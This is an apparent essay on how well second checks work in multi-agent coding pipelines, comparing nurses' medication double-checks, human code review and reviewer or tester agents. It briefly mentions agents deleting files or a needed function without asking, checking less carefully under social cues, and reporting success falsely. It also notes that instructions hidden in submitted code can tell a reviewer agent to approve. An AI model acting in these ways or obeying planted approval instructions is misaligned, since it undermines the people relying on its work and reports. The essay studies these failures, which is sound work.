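The receiver has to read the source, though, and a case that Cooper and Kamdar discuss shows how easily that step is missed. Doctors had tried and failed to remove a drain from a patient's spine, and wrote in the chart that the next attempt should be under general anaesthetic. The five anaesthetists on duty the next morning all knew this. The operation was delayed until the evening, when the on-call anaesthetist, who had experience with such drains, offered to take the case. The head anaesthetist agreed but did not tell her about the plan. She did not read the chart, and pulled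 on the drain while the patient was awake. It broke, and a surgeon had to remove the piece left in the spinal canal.

Agents also skip records they have access to, as the service agents in Ma and colleagues' compensation workflow did more often under pressure. Developers are therefore probably safer putting the original request directly into the receiving agent's input than letting the agent decide whether to fetch it. This gives every agent more text to process, which matters more when the source is a long filing than when it is one sentence from a shop.

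MewDesign has built its pipeline around this idea. Each agent reloads the records it needs at the start of every run instead of relying on a summary from another agent. The building agent reads both the original issue and the approved plan, so it could notice that one has "delivery" where the other has "order". The person who has to approve the plan before building starts could notice this too. Pang and colleagues describe the reviewing agent as comparing the code with the plan, the tests and the automatic checks, and in the refund example all of those would match.

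## Second checks by people: medication and code

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them, and many software companies have a second programmer read new code. The reasoning is much the same as for adding a reviewer agent. If one person catches 70% of errors and another catches 70% of the rest, 9% get through. Cymek (2024) uses these numbers in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* to show what a second person could add in theory, but warns that people who do the same task are rarely independent of each other.

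### What makes a check independent

In an independent check, the checker works out the answer before seeing anyone else's. In an informed check (nursing researchers call it "primed"), the checker sees or hears the first answer and decides whether it is right.

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, so the correct dose is 300 mg, but the nurse calculates 200 mg. A colleague who calculates the dose independently gets 300 mg, and the different answers reveal the mistake. If the nurse instead asks "200 milligrams, right?", the colleague may look for reasons to agree, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

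Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, point out that "double-checking" covers different mental tasks. Calculating a dose produces new information. Checking, in their sense, compares information from two sources, such as a label and a prescription. In a "plausibility review", the checker judges from their own knowledge whether the prescription makes sense. A second calculation is independent if the second person works out and writes down an answer before comparing it with the first. A comparison can't be fully independent, because the checker has to read both items.

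The distinction may explain an odd result from a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. When two nurses had to check, all the pairs noticed a wrong drug, but only a third noticed a wrong dose. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that nurses could find the wrong drug by comparing labels, but had to know the correct dose to find the wrong dose.

In the refund example, the reviewer compares the code with the specification, and they match. It would take a plausibility review to notice that refund periods often start at delivery. Independence from the coder's answer wouldn't help much here. Two nurses who separately calculate a dose from the wrong prescription will both get the wrong dose, and a tester who writes tests from the planner's specification without looking at the code will likewise repeat the specification's mistake.

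### What nurses do when the rules require a double-check

In 2016, observers working for the health researcher Johanna Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medication. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses double-checked 3,332 of them (93.5%), but only 36 of these checks (1% of the required number) were independent. In the rest, the first nurse had told the second nurse at least some of what the second was supposed to verify.

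A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These counts include departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong doses. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

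The study found no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, and nurses may have skipped it for doses they thought were simple. With only 36 independent checks, the study also couldn't test whether independence helps.

Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy left the choice to them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses. Less experienced nurses chose to check more often, which suggests that they asked for help when unsure. A check may help more when someone has a specific doubt, though the doses nurses chose to check may have differed in other ways.

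The study mostly counted departures from the prescriber's order and from the instructions for giving the drug. If a doctor prescribed the wrong drug and a nurse gave it, the study could therefore record no error by the nurse. Judging the refund program against the planner's specification has the same problem.

The nurses had a policy that described an independent check step by step. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes second checks there as "largely performative" and attributes this partly to lack of time. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse hinder double-checking.

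These obstacles matter much less for agents. A developer can easily keep the first answer out of the checker's input every time. Many pipelines do the opposite. In *Agents with Feelings?*, for example, the reviewer is told that all public tests have passed.

### The wider evidence, and a trial of independent checks

A systematic review by Alain Koyama and colleagues covered 13 studies of medication double-checking, of which only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses double-checked as required. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say two checkers are better than one.

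In its response, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, agreed that good studies are scarce but still recommended independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists some of the favourable evidence, including a 1998 study in which an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors. But that study was about pharmacies, where errors may be easier to catch than at the bedside.

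*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published by Westbrook's group in 2026, reports the first experiment designed to compare the two methods. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses prepared and gave medications that contained planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a separate check by a colleague. The last column below is a calculation of how many errors a pair would catch if each nurse caught as many as a nurse working alone and their misses were independent.

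| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught with an independent double-check | Expected from two unrelated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second check produced about half the gain expected from simple arithmetic. Experienced nurses came close to the expected gain, but less experienced nurses gained nothing. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors working alone than when they checked first and knew a colleague would check after them. Psychologists call this social loafing, a drop in individual effort when people share a task.

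Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues from these studies that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they want one. She also reports that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months. That is encouraging, but a comparison over time at one unit could miss a small increase in rare, serious mistakes.

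The case against double-checking every dose is strong, mostly because the checks take so much time. In the Sydney study, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. An agent's check takes far less time, so a gain of 11 percentage points could easily be worthwhile in a pipeline even if it isn't on a ward.

Cymek tested what happens when a second inspector can see the first one's findings. Volunteers searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on breast cancer screening, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. Neither inspector reduced their effort when the second could not see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching, but they marked about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, two inspectors together found more targets than one person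 working alone.

Cymek describes an earlier study of people proofreading a document. The second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors if a very reliable person had already checked it, but not if the first reader was less reliable. An informed check may therefore be weakest where the earlier work is usually good and the remaining errors are hard to find.

### From formal inspections to modern code review

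Software teams have checked one another's work systematically since at least the 1970s. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal method used at IBM. A team of about four people inspects the design before anyone writes code, and then inspects the code before anyone tests it. The team includes the designer, the coder, a tester and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. It works in five steps:

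1. **Overview:** the designer explains the design to the group.
2. **Preparation:** each person studies the documents alone, along with lists of common errors.
3. **Inspection:** one member, usually the coder, explains the work in their own words, covering every branch of the logic. The others look for errors but don't discuss how to fix them.
4. **Rework:** the designer or coder fixes the errors.
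5. **Follow-up:** the moderator makes sure of the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

At an insurance company, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In a larger IBM project, inspections caught about two thirds. These catch rates are high, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Fagan presents them as examples of what inspections had achieved, not as typical results.

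Fagan's reviewers saw the author's work, so their checks were informed. But they also had the higher-level specifications, and the people responsible for earlier stages were present. With a review like this in the refund example, someone could have asked the planner where "30 days from order" came from.

Most teams now use a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read a change online and comment on it before it goes into the shared code. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius (2009) classified 759 problems that people found in company and student code reviews. About 75% were maintainability problems, such as confusing names or code that would be hard to change later, and had no effect on what the program visibly did.

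Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) found a similar gap between expectations and results at Microsoft. The reason developers and managers most often gave for reviewing code was to find faults. But only about one in seven of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned a fault, and those were mostly small mistakes in logic. Reviews also spread knowledge through the team and produced suggestions for better solutions. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the reason for it, which suggests that they often lacked the context to find deeper problems.

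Neither study gives a catch rate. A reviewer who writes one comment about a fault and six about style may have found the only fault in the code or missed ten others. For the same reason, a long list of sensible comments from a reviewer agent doesn't show that the agent would have caught a wrong refund rule. Maintainability still matters for later errors, as when the nushell agent deleted a function that later features would need.

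Shane McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied whether code review affects the quality of the finished product in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that parts of the code with low review coverage (the share of changes that someone reviewed) had up to two additional faults after release. Parts with low participation, for example where nobody discussed a change, had up to five. This suggests that signing off on a change does less to prevent faults than engaging with the code.

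Andrey Krutauz and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google Chrome. They found that the apparent effect of review changed a lot depending on which other factors they included in their models, and that models without review predicted faults at least as well. Review may still prevent faults, but we can't tell from these records how many, partly because teams may review risky code more carefully.

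### How a backup can make things worse

None of these studies found that adding a second checker made the final result clearly worse, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it can. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the 11 September 2001 attacks by warning that extra guards could increase the risk of a successful attack. He gave three reasons: backups can fail through a shared cause, people can rely on one another and do less, and an organisation can take greater risks because it has a backup.

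In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some might still help substantially. Sagan acknowledged this. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built the three effects into a computer simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of them, including the danger from shared causes. A simulation can show that an effect is possible under its assumptions, but not how common it is at real sites.

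Agents can clearly fail through shared causes, since a coder and a reviewer often have the same base model and the same specification. To measure the effect, a developer can plant errors and record which ones each checker misses. If two checkers each miss 30% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 9%. If both miss 25%, the second checker has added only five points to the catch rate. (John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a well-known experiment on this with human programmers.)

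Sagan's point about shared causes also covers backups that cause damage. Every new guard is another person who might help the attackers. Similarly, a reviewer agent with permission to edit code can spoil correct work, so a developer also needs to count how often the reviewer turns a correct draft into a wrong one.

It's less clear that an agent would check less carefully because another agent is also checking. Agents don't get tired or bored, but they may have learned from human writing that approved work needs less scrutiny. Ma and colleagues' reviewer agent opened fewer evidence records when a vice president had made the claim it was investigating, which shows that a social cue can reduce an agent's checking. They didn't test whether having another checker does the same.

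Researchers could easily test this by giving a reviewer agent the same faulty code many times and, in a random half of the runs, adding a sentence saying that another agent has already approved it or will check it later. They could then compare how many files the agent opens, how many tests it runs (if it can run them), and how many planted errors it catches. A lower catch rate would show harm, but less work alone would not, because Cymek's second inspectors also searched for less time without marking fewer targets.

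Greater risk-taking is a different problem, because the work can become more dangerous even if the checking is as careful as before. Radar led the ships' captains Perrow describes to sail faster through fog. Similarly, a coder agent might make larger changes or delete files without asking if its instructions mention a reviewer. The same kind of experiment could test this by varying whether the instructions mention a reviewer and counting the coder's risky actions.

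I suspect the people who run the pipeline are more likely to respond this way than the agents. Cursor deliberately let small errors stand because it expected other agents to fix them, which may well have been a sensible trade for speed. The danger is greater when a company replaces a better check with an agent. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of faults, and the company adds a reviewer agent that catches 40%. If people keep reading as carefully as before and the two miss unrelated faults, the share that gets through falls from 40% to 24%. If the company stops human review because of the agent, the share rises to 60%. An evaluation of the agent alone would give the same catch rate in both cases, so evidence of this effect has to include how much code people still read and how many faults reach customers.

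## Reviewer agents that read the work

A reviewer agent's catch rate alone doesn't show whether it improves the finished work, because many reviewers can also change what they read and may break correct programs as well as fix faulty ones. Which effect is larger depends on the reviewer and on how good the drafts already are.

### What happens in a review pass

In a review pass, an agent receives a piece of work and something to judge it against, such as a specification. It returns a verdict, comments or a new version of the work.

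Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple form of review in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. The reviewer saw a programming problem and a draft solution but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the draft or a corrected version, which replaced the draft without further checks.

CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent with more than 200,000 installations by March 2026, receives far more information. According to Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, it uses a copy of the whole project, the output of more than 25 automatic code checkers, past issue reports and developers' earlier feedback. It comments on a proposed change, and developers decide what to do about each comment, whereas in *Agents with Feelings?* the comments go back to the agent that wrote the code.

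The damage from a wrong verdict depends on how the review is used. A developer who receives a bad comment can ignore it and loses only the time spent reading it. If the reviewer's version replaces the draft, a bad change goes straight into the finished work. If the verdict goes to a coder agent, a false objection may lead it to alter correct code or use up the remaining rounds.

### When review raises accuracy

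Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right before review. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer makes right, and the break rate *b* is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. After review, accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term counts the right drafts that survive, and the second counts the wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes. Review helps if it fixes more drafts than it breaks, so (1 − *a*)*f* must be larger than *ab*. Rearranged, the condition is

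*f*/*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a draft is right. It is 1 when half the drafts are right, 9 when 90% are, and 99 when 99% are. Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones, a ratio of 12. It would raise a writer's accuracy from 80% to 88%, but lower a better writer's from 95% to about 93%. The break-even point is a writer accuracy of about 92%. So if a developer upgrades the coder agent but not the reviewer, a reviewer that used to raise accuracy can start to lower it.

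The fix rate is usually lower than the catch rate, because the reviewer has to notice the error and repair it correctly. A false alarm breaks a correct draft only if the resulting change introduces an error, so a reviewer that constantly tidies correct code may have a high false alarm rate but a low break rate.

The rule treats all wrong drafts as equally bad and leaves out the cost of the review. Its result, like a catch rate, depends on whether "right" means matching the specification or doing what the user wanted.

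### Claude and Codex as writers and reviewers

Xiang and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems with hidden tests. Each agent wrote alone, reviewed its own drafts and reviewed the other's, which makes six conditions. The last two columns show the results of applying the rule to their counts.

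| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Accuracy before and after | *f*/*b* | *f*/*b* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% | 2.4 | 10.6 |

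Codex's drafts had a lot of room for improvement, so either reviewer helped. Claude's drafts had little room for improvement, and when Codex reviewed them, it broke more than four for every one it fixed. At the same fix and break rates, Codex's reviews would help another writer only if that writer was right less than about 71% of the time.

Claude writing alone got 106 problems right, two more than Claude reviewing Codex's drafts. That difference could easily be chance, but the reviewed version took longer and cost about twice as much ($0.44 per problem against $0.23). On these problems, a developer with access to both agents would do best to let Claude write the program and skip the review. The 18-point gain from Claude's reviews matters only to someone who has to start from Codex's drafts.

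Some of these rates are very uncertain. Only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong, so a fix rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The harm from Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons).

Xiang and colleagues also read some of the changes and found that helpful reviews tended to repair one flaw and keep the rest of the draft. In one harmful review, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. In another, it deleted a check needed for a rare case. The researchers did not count how often each reviewer rewrote a draft, so the pattern is only suggestive. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program. If several others were like this, 26 of 33 overstates Claude's ability to find faults in reasoning.

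The instructions may have encouraged unnecessary rewriting because they required the reviewer to output a full program every time. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change. They didn't test this, but the rule shows why it might work. When most drafts are right, a small fall in the break rate saves more programs than a similar rise in the fix rate. For a writer at Claude's level, lowering the break rate by one percentage point saves as many programs as raising the fix rate by 10.6 points.

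On contest problems, the reviewer had the advantage of working from the full original problem rather than another agent's version of it.

### Correcting others' mistakes and correcting one's own

The Claude and Codex study does not clearly support one reason for using a separate reviewer, the idea that models correct others' mistakes better than their own. Claude fixed 79% of Codex's wrong drafts and 30% of its own, but Codex fixed 64% of its own and 30% of Claude's. A simpler explanation for both results is that Codex's mistakes were easier to fix. Claude spent an average of 86 seconds on a draft and Codex 39, so Claude may have already removed the errors that a second reading would catch.

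Claude fixed five more of Codex's wrong drafts than Codex did. But Claude was also the better programmer, and the study can't separate the effect of its skill from the effect of using a different model. Olausson and colleagues had earlier found that skill matters. According to Xiang and colleagues' summary of that work, models gained only modestly from repairing their own code because their feedback on it was poor. The gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's drafts. Debugging by people also worked much better than the models' feedback on their own code.

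*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides a cleaner test by placing identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. The fourteen models, none of which had been trained to reason at length before answering, corrected the errors much less often when they were in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. This suggests that the models could correct the errors but tended not to while continuing their own text.

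If that is right, a developer can get much of the benefit by opening a new session of the same model and presenting the draft as someone else's work. Codex's review of its own work roughly followed this approach, since the reviewer's instructions presented the draft as a submitted solution, and accuracy rose by 13 points. Switching models as well probably helps mainly if the new model is stronger or makes different mistakes.

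Self-review can also make answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to look for problems in its own answers to school maths questions and improve them. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. At that starting accuracy, review helps only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 21 times the share of right answers it breaks. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models need an even higher ratio because their first drafts are better.

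### Reviewers that reject correct code

Reviewers break correct drafts partly because they see faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge whether each program met the written requirement without running it. Jin and Chen asked for three kinds of answer: a yes or no, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with an explanation and, if the verdict was no, a corrected program.

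The table shows three of the five models on HumanEval, one of the three task sets. All five models had higher false alarm rates on another set, MBPP.

| Model | What it had to give | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
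| | Verdict and explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

With its longest prompt, GPT-4o caught 4 more faulty programs than with the plain yes-or-no prompt, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. The longest prompt would get a perfect score on a planted-error test that used only faulty programs, because such a test would not count wrongly rejected programs.

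False alarms matter more when most drafts are correct. If 90 of 100 drafts are correct and the reviewer rejects faulty and correct drafts at the same rates as Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the longest prompt, it will reject about 10 faulty drafts and 32 correct ones, so three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken. A coder agent that acts on every rejection would then spend most of its revisions on correct code.

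Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it had added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Rejections over style were rare. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom correctly but named the right type of fault only 59% of the time. An agent that follows a wrong diagnosis may repair the wrong thing.

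Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by running the code. When a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a fix, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, the filter overruled the rejection. On average, this cut the false alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, though the share of faulty programs accepted rose slightly for most models. But the benchmark's tests also determine which programs count as correct, so the filter was close to having the answers. A pipeline that has to write all its own tests would probably gain less.

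These models are well behind the best of late 2026. Some task descriptions are also vague enough to allow a reasonable reading that the benchmark doesn't accept, so a sensible objection could count as a false alarm. The much newer agents in the contest study broke only 3% to 12% of correct drafts. This rate isn't directly comparable to the false alarm rate, because an unnecessary change that leaves a program working counts as a false alarm but not as a break.

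### How developers respond to CodeRabbit

Outside experiments, nobody has a list of which comments are correct, so researchers look at how developers respond to them. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, discussed 7.3% with a colleague and rejected 56.3%.

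Of the 56.3% of comments that developers rejected, 43% were false alarms that described a problem that did not exist, or about 24% of all comments. Another 42% of the rejected comments were valid points that the developer didn't want to act on, for example because the code was a prototype and deliberately had no error handling. The rest were redundant or outside the purpose of the change.

Several features of the study probably push the rejection figure up. Only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received any reply, and developers who disagree have more reason to reply than those who agree, who may simply fix the code. GPT-5.1 sorted nearly all the replies and was told to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed an intention to act or called in another person. Acceptance also rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years.

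About three quarters of CodeRabbit's comments concerned how the program works, whereas about three quarters of the problems in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study of human reviews concerned maintainability. Developers dismissed CodeRabbit's comments on function as invalid more often than its other comments.

One of those comments shows how a reviewer can go wrong even when it has a whole project to read. CodeRabbit warned that a page might load more results forever and marked the problem as critical. The developer replied that this could not happen because the server decides whether there is another page, a fact that wasn't in the code under review. Missing information caused a false alarm here, whereas in the refund example it leads to a missed error.

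The study can't show how many faults CodeRabbit missed. A developer could accept all of an agent's comments and still release a program with a serious error that the agent never mentioned.

### Superficial checks in early agent teams

The first large study of failures in agent teams (Cemri et al., 2025) had already found reviewers that missed serious errors. It classified failures using a scheme called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). To develop it, six experts read 150 logs of agent teams, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without preset categories. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely. The researchers then used OpenAI's o1 model to label 1,642 logs from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT.

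The result is a list of fourteen types of failure in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures labelled.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), departing from the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Coordination between agents (32%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
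| Verification (24%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Systems with an explicit checking role, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, generally had fewer total failures. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that such checks help, but the comparison is weak evidence because the systems worked on different tasks and differed in many other ways. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had far fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but about 1.6 times as many verification failures.

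In the logs, many checkers had instructions to check thoroughly but only looked at whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" notes. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed review but did not follow the rules of chess. A reviewer that compared the program with those rules could have found the fault.

Cemri and colleagues then added a step to ChatDev that checked the program against the overall goal of the task. With the same model, success rose by 15.6 percentage points, or about five more programs on a benchmark of about 30. In a separate test, clearer role descriptions raised it by 9.4 points. The sample is small and the model was GPT-4o, but unlike the comparison between systems, this experiment tested the same system with and without a check. It also suggests that what a reviewer checks the work against may matter more than whether the pipeline has a reviewer.

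In a December post written with IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and found incorrect verification in nearly all the failures. They advise developers to require outside evidence of success, such as a cleared alert, and not to rely on a model's own report of success.

MAST's categories also depend on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep private information. Three of MAST's failure types don't arise in these teams, including repeated steps, the most common type in the original study. The teams also have failures that MAST doesn't include, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Pitre and colleagues, who built a separate classification from failed debates, found that 50 logs revealed all their broad categories, but even 500 missed some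 rare types. By that standard, MAST's 150 logs were probably enough to find the broad categories but not every rare type.

Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong (2026), in *UA-ChatDev*, modified ChatDev to direct checking to where it is most needed. Their system calculates how uncertain the model is about each response from the probabilities it gave to its own words. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the system searches the web before continuing. The share of programs that ran without crashing rose from 79% to 84% with one small model and from 78% to 86% with another. They did not measure whether the programs did what the user wanted. This method would help with an unfamiliar code library, but probably not with a rule that the planner misstated confidently.

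### A manager agent that usually approved

Agents also review decisions, which can't be checked by running tests. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

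The manager agent, Seymour Cash, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the leniency only changed form. The shop began to make money, but it had also gained better tools and newer models, and Anthropic suspects that the shop improved in spite of Seymour Cash.

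The manager approved nearly 90% of requests, but most of them may have been reasonable, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were. The rise in refunds is stronger evidence against the manager, because its purpose was to stop Claudius from giving money away. In another case, a staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both in favor until another staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

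Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Experiments on shared errors could show how much a different model would help. A required procedure worked better than the manager. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and its quotes became more realistic. The procedure gave Claudius new information, which a second opinion from the same model did not.

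### The case for replacing human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring people to review routine changes and let agents do it. The essay reports no new experiment. It combines three arguments:

- Agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people. They can look for faults, enforce style, and explain changes to the rest of the team, and they can read the full project history and run the tests while doing so.
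- Human review of agent-written code is mostly a formality. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so people approve it without the effort that real scrutiny would take.
- Human review is expensive. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on it, and the queue grows as agents write more code.

The second argument is the strongest, and it fits the evidence that human reviewers comment mostly on maintainability. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that agents review well. Monperrus relies on studies that compare the quality of agents' and people's comments, and on benchmarks where agents solve programming tasks. Neither measures an agent reviewer's fix and break rates, and the contest study shows that a capable programmer can be a harmful reviewer.

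Monperrus answers five objections, the first of which is that agents miss faults and approve with unwarranted confidence. Monperrus proposes using several independent reviewers, requiring them all to agree, and training them to admit uncertainty. Requiring unanimity can reject more correct programs, though. If two reviewers each reject 36% of correct programs and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will block 59% of correct programs. The second reviewer adds little if their mistakes are closely related.

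Monperrus similarly proposes specialised security reviewers to address the related worry that a model may overlook the security flaws it tends to write. Monperrus also argues that reviewers of individual changes seldom protect a system's long-term design anyway, so companies should protect it through separate design reviews. In Monperrus's view, ethical judgement belongs in setting requirements and monitoring the finished product, and people should still decide on high-risk changes. These replies are reasonable if companies do this other work, but a company that drops human review to save time may skip it.

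Monperrus concedes that there is no full solution to the remaining objection, which is that someone who submits code can hide instructions in it, such as a comment telling the reviewer agent to approve. This is a serious problem when agents automatically accept or reject code from strangers. It matters less in a closed pipeline, but agents there also read web pages and other people's code.

The proposal would keep human oversight for some work, including changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The refund program fits that description, but a reviewer that saw only the specification would have no reason to ask for human review.

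## Tester agents that run the work

A tester agent can run a program to see what it does, while a reviewer agent can only predict this. But running the program doesn't show what it should do, so the tester usually has to learn that from an earlier agent.

### What running the code adds

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough comparison between reading code and running it. A programmer agent writes the code, and a test designer agent writes tests from the task description without seeing the code. A script then runs the tests and sends any error messages to the programmer, which tries again. The table gives the share of short programming tasks that this system solved with GPT-3.5 in each of two sets.

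| Setup | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Programmer reads the designer's tests, but nothing runs them | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| The script runs the tests, one round | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| The script runs the tests, five rounds | 79.9% | 89.9% |

Reading the tests helped much less than seeing the results of running them. A newer model would probably predict the behaviour of such short programs better than GPT-3.5 did. In a large project, though, behaviour also depends on databases, browsers and library versions that the code alone doesn't show.

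After a program runs, someone still has to decide whether its output is right. The part of a test that states the correct result is the test oracle, and the difficulty of working out that result is the oracle problem. A tester can recognize a crash with almost no oracle, because hardly any program is supposed to crash. But it can't tell a wrong refund decision from a right one unless it knows that the shop counts the refund period from delivery.

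### Three sources for the oracle

A tester agent can take its expected results from the user's request, the planner's specification or the finished code. The table shows which of three mistakes in the refund program can be caught by tests based on each source.

| Mistake | Tests from the shop's request | Tests from the specification | Tests from the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner writes "order" instead of "delivery" | Can reveal it | Pass | Pass |
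| The coder types 20 days instead of 30 | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Pass |
| The shop never said what happens when an order arrives in two parcels, and the program counts from the first | Have no stated answer to check against | Have no stated answer, unless the planner added one | Pass |

Because of the coder's mistake, the program refuses a refund to a customer who orders on 1 March and asks for the refund on 26 March, which is within 30 days under either version of the rule. A tester working from the specification would expect a refund, so its test would fail and expose the error. A tester working only from the code, with its 20-day limit, might well write a test that requires the refusal.

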